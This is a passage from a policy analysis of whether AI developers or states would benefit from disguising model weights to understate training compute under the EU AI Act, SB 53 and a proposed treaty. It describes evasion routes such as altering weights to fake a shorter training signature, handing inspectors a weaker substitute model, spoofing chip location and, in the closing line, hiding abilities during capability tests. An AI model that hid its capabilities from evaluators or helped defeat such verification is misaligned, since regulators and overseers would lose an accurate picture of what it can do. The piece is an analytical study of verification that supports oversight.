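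The third row has a generous allowance, but the task is much harder because the developer has to make a model with 200 tokens per parameter look like one with 15. Borodin and colleagues saw outliers and narrow peaks appear in attention spectra within roughly this range. If those features depend on the ratio of tokens to parameters rather than the absolute number of tokens, an expert might be able to tell the example's true and declared lengths apart by eye. Forgetting also grows with roughly the square of the distance the weights move, so the damage might use up the larger allowance, though nobody has measured whether it would.

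### What a company stands to gain and lose

A less capable model loses a company sales. A drop of a point or two on a benchmark matters a great deal if a competitor sells something almost as good, but very little otherwise. Suppose the example's model earns €500 million a year and a slightly weaker one would earn 2% less. The company would then lose €10 million a year, nearly as much as it paid for the pretraining compute. Understating compute would be worthwhile only if the duties it avoided cost more than that.

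The companies that can best afford to disguise a model's compute would save the least by doing so, because they already have the teams and procedures the duties require. A small developer would save proportionally more, but that motive is also weaker, at least in California, where developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter reporting duties.

The maximum EU fine grows with a company's turnover. At a turnover of €10 billion it is €300 million, so each 1% chance of that fine could add €3 million to the expected cost. A recall would cost more than the fine if Europe were a large part of the model's market. The Commission may not go straight to the maximum, because it describes informal talks with providers as its first tool and fines should be proportionate to the breach.

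Employees are the people most likely to discover an understated compute figure. Many would know roughly how long it took to pretrain a model on 20 trillion tokens, and any of them could notice that the published figure was half the true one. For models above its threshold, SB 53 entitles whistleblowers to monthly updates on the investigation, and the law firm Steptoe notes that it lets them sue if their employer retaliates. MIRI expects companies to be less willing than states to break the rules, and considers some of the methods it proposes for treaties excessive for domestic regulation.

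Given these terms, it is hard to construct a realistic case in which a company would benefit from disguising a model to escape today's duties, because the cheapest alternatives are lawful and the extra ability is small. The exception would be a company that expected classification to bring a serious restriction, such as an order to delay a release. G would then be the value of the release itself.

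### What a state stands to gain and lose

A state bound by a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose would be in a different position, because the forbidden model might give it a military or economic lead. They cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, twice the declared compute is worth about eight months of algorithmic progress, and 13 times as much, as in the treaty case, is worth about two years and four months. The lead might last longer than that, because the treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms, which would make it harder for compliant states to catch up.

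But the state would have to hide far more than a signature. Under the proposal, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about 24 years at full speed to perform 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. To finish in 90 days at half of peak speed, the state would need about 3,100 of them, costing nearly $100 million at the price Scher and colleagues give. It would also have to hide the building and its power supply from foreign intelligence agencies and keep its engineers silent. The compute for a disguising fine-tune would cost little by comparison.

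A state that managed all this might not need to disguise the weights. Unlike a company that earns money by selling access to its model, a state can use a model in secret, and inspectors won't measure weights that nobody has declared. The disguise becomes useful only if the state wants to use the model openly, for example in industry, where others might ask how it was trained. The state might then claim that the model is legal or that it predates the agreement. An inspector could use ancestry fingerprints to test whether it predates the agreement if the supposed original was public.

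The treaty would also make signatures more informative by giving inspectors comparison models of known training length, which they lack today. The coalition could request checkpoints, including the finished model, from any approved run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of these runs would have to declare their code and data and use approved techniques. Within a few years, inspectors could have a large collection of models with verified compute, and a model declared at 9 × 10²³ FLOP might look out of place among them.

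States can also resist the other checks in ways that companies cannot. MIRI says existing chip security would not stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and faking its location. It also notes that verifiers need to confirm that the model they evaluate is the one in use, since a state could hand over a weaker one. Substituting a weaker model would be simpler than altering the real one, and would not reduce the real model's ability.

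The penalty for discovery has no fixed limit. Under the draft, any developer that breaks the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. Enforcement starts with diplomacy and sanctions and can escalate to actions that disrupt the project. With F so large, even a small reduction in the chance of discovery could justify an expensive fine-tune, the opposite of the company's position. The same large F should also deter the state from cheating, unless it thinks the lead would protect it from the consequences, a judgement that estimates of compute and lost ability can't settle.

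### Whether pretraining compute still measures what matters

All of this assumes that pretraining compute is worth regulating. The European Commission itself calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Epoch AI, in a 2025 essay with Google DeepMind's policy writers, argues that the proxy is getting worse. When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers have since moved to reasoning training, which teaches a model, often through reinforcement learning, to work through problems at length before answering.

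Reasoning training can add a lot of ability for relatively little compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which probably started from GPT-4o and likely used extra compute equal to less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and o1 scored 77%. Spending the same compute on more pretraining would have changed the score very little. Epoch AI also reports that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pretraining was growing four- to fivefold a year.

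If this is right, the gain from hiding pretraining compute shrinks. An honest developer with half the pretraining could make up much of the difference through reasoning training, so the second 10 trillion tokens would be worth less than the scaling formula implies. Lost ability might also matter less, because a developer could use reasoning training to repair a damaged model. These repairs would hardly affect the disguise, because reinforcement learning seems to change the weights very little.

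The AI Act counts the compute for reinforcement learning towards the total, but a signature of pretraining length would not measure it. If reinforcement learning for reasoning becomes most of the compute, a developer could describe its pretraining truthfully and understate the rest, and an inspector examining the weights would find nothing that contradicts the developer's account.

Epoch AI answers its own objection by arguing that regulators need compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, which is easier than predicting exactly what each model can do. Developers allocate compute before training starts, auditors can check it afterwards, and it can be compared across companies. The strongest models are still likely to come from the largest compute budgets. Scher and colleagues use compute in their treaty for a similar reason. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but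 nobody can confidently predict that before training one. Their separate, tenfold lower cap on post-training also partly answers the objection, since it doesn't let a developer replace pretraining with the same amount of reasoning training.

Reasoning training also depends on a strong pretrained model. If two developers had the same budget for reinforcement learning but one had secretly pretrained for twice as long, their models would still differ in ability, though perhaps by less than before. Epoch AI suggests combining compute with direct tests of ability, which would further reduce the benefit of understating compute. To pass such tests, a developer would have to give up the abilities gained from the extra compute or hide them during testing.
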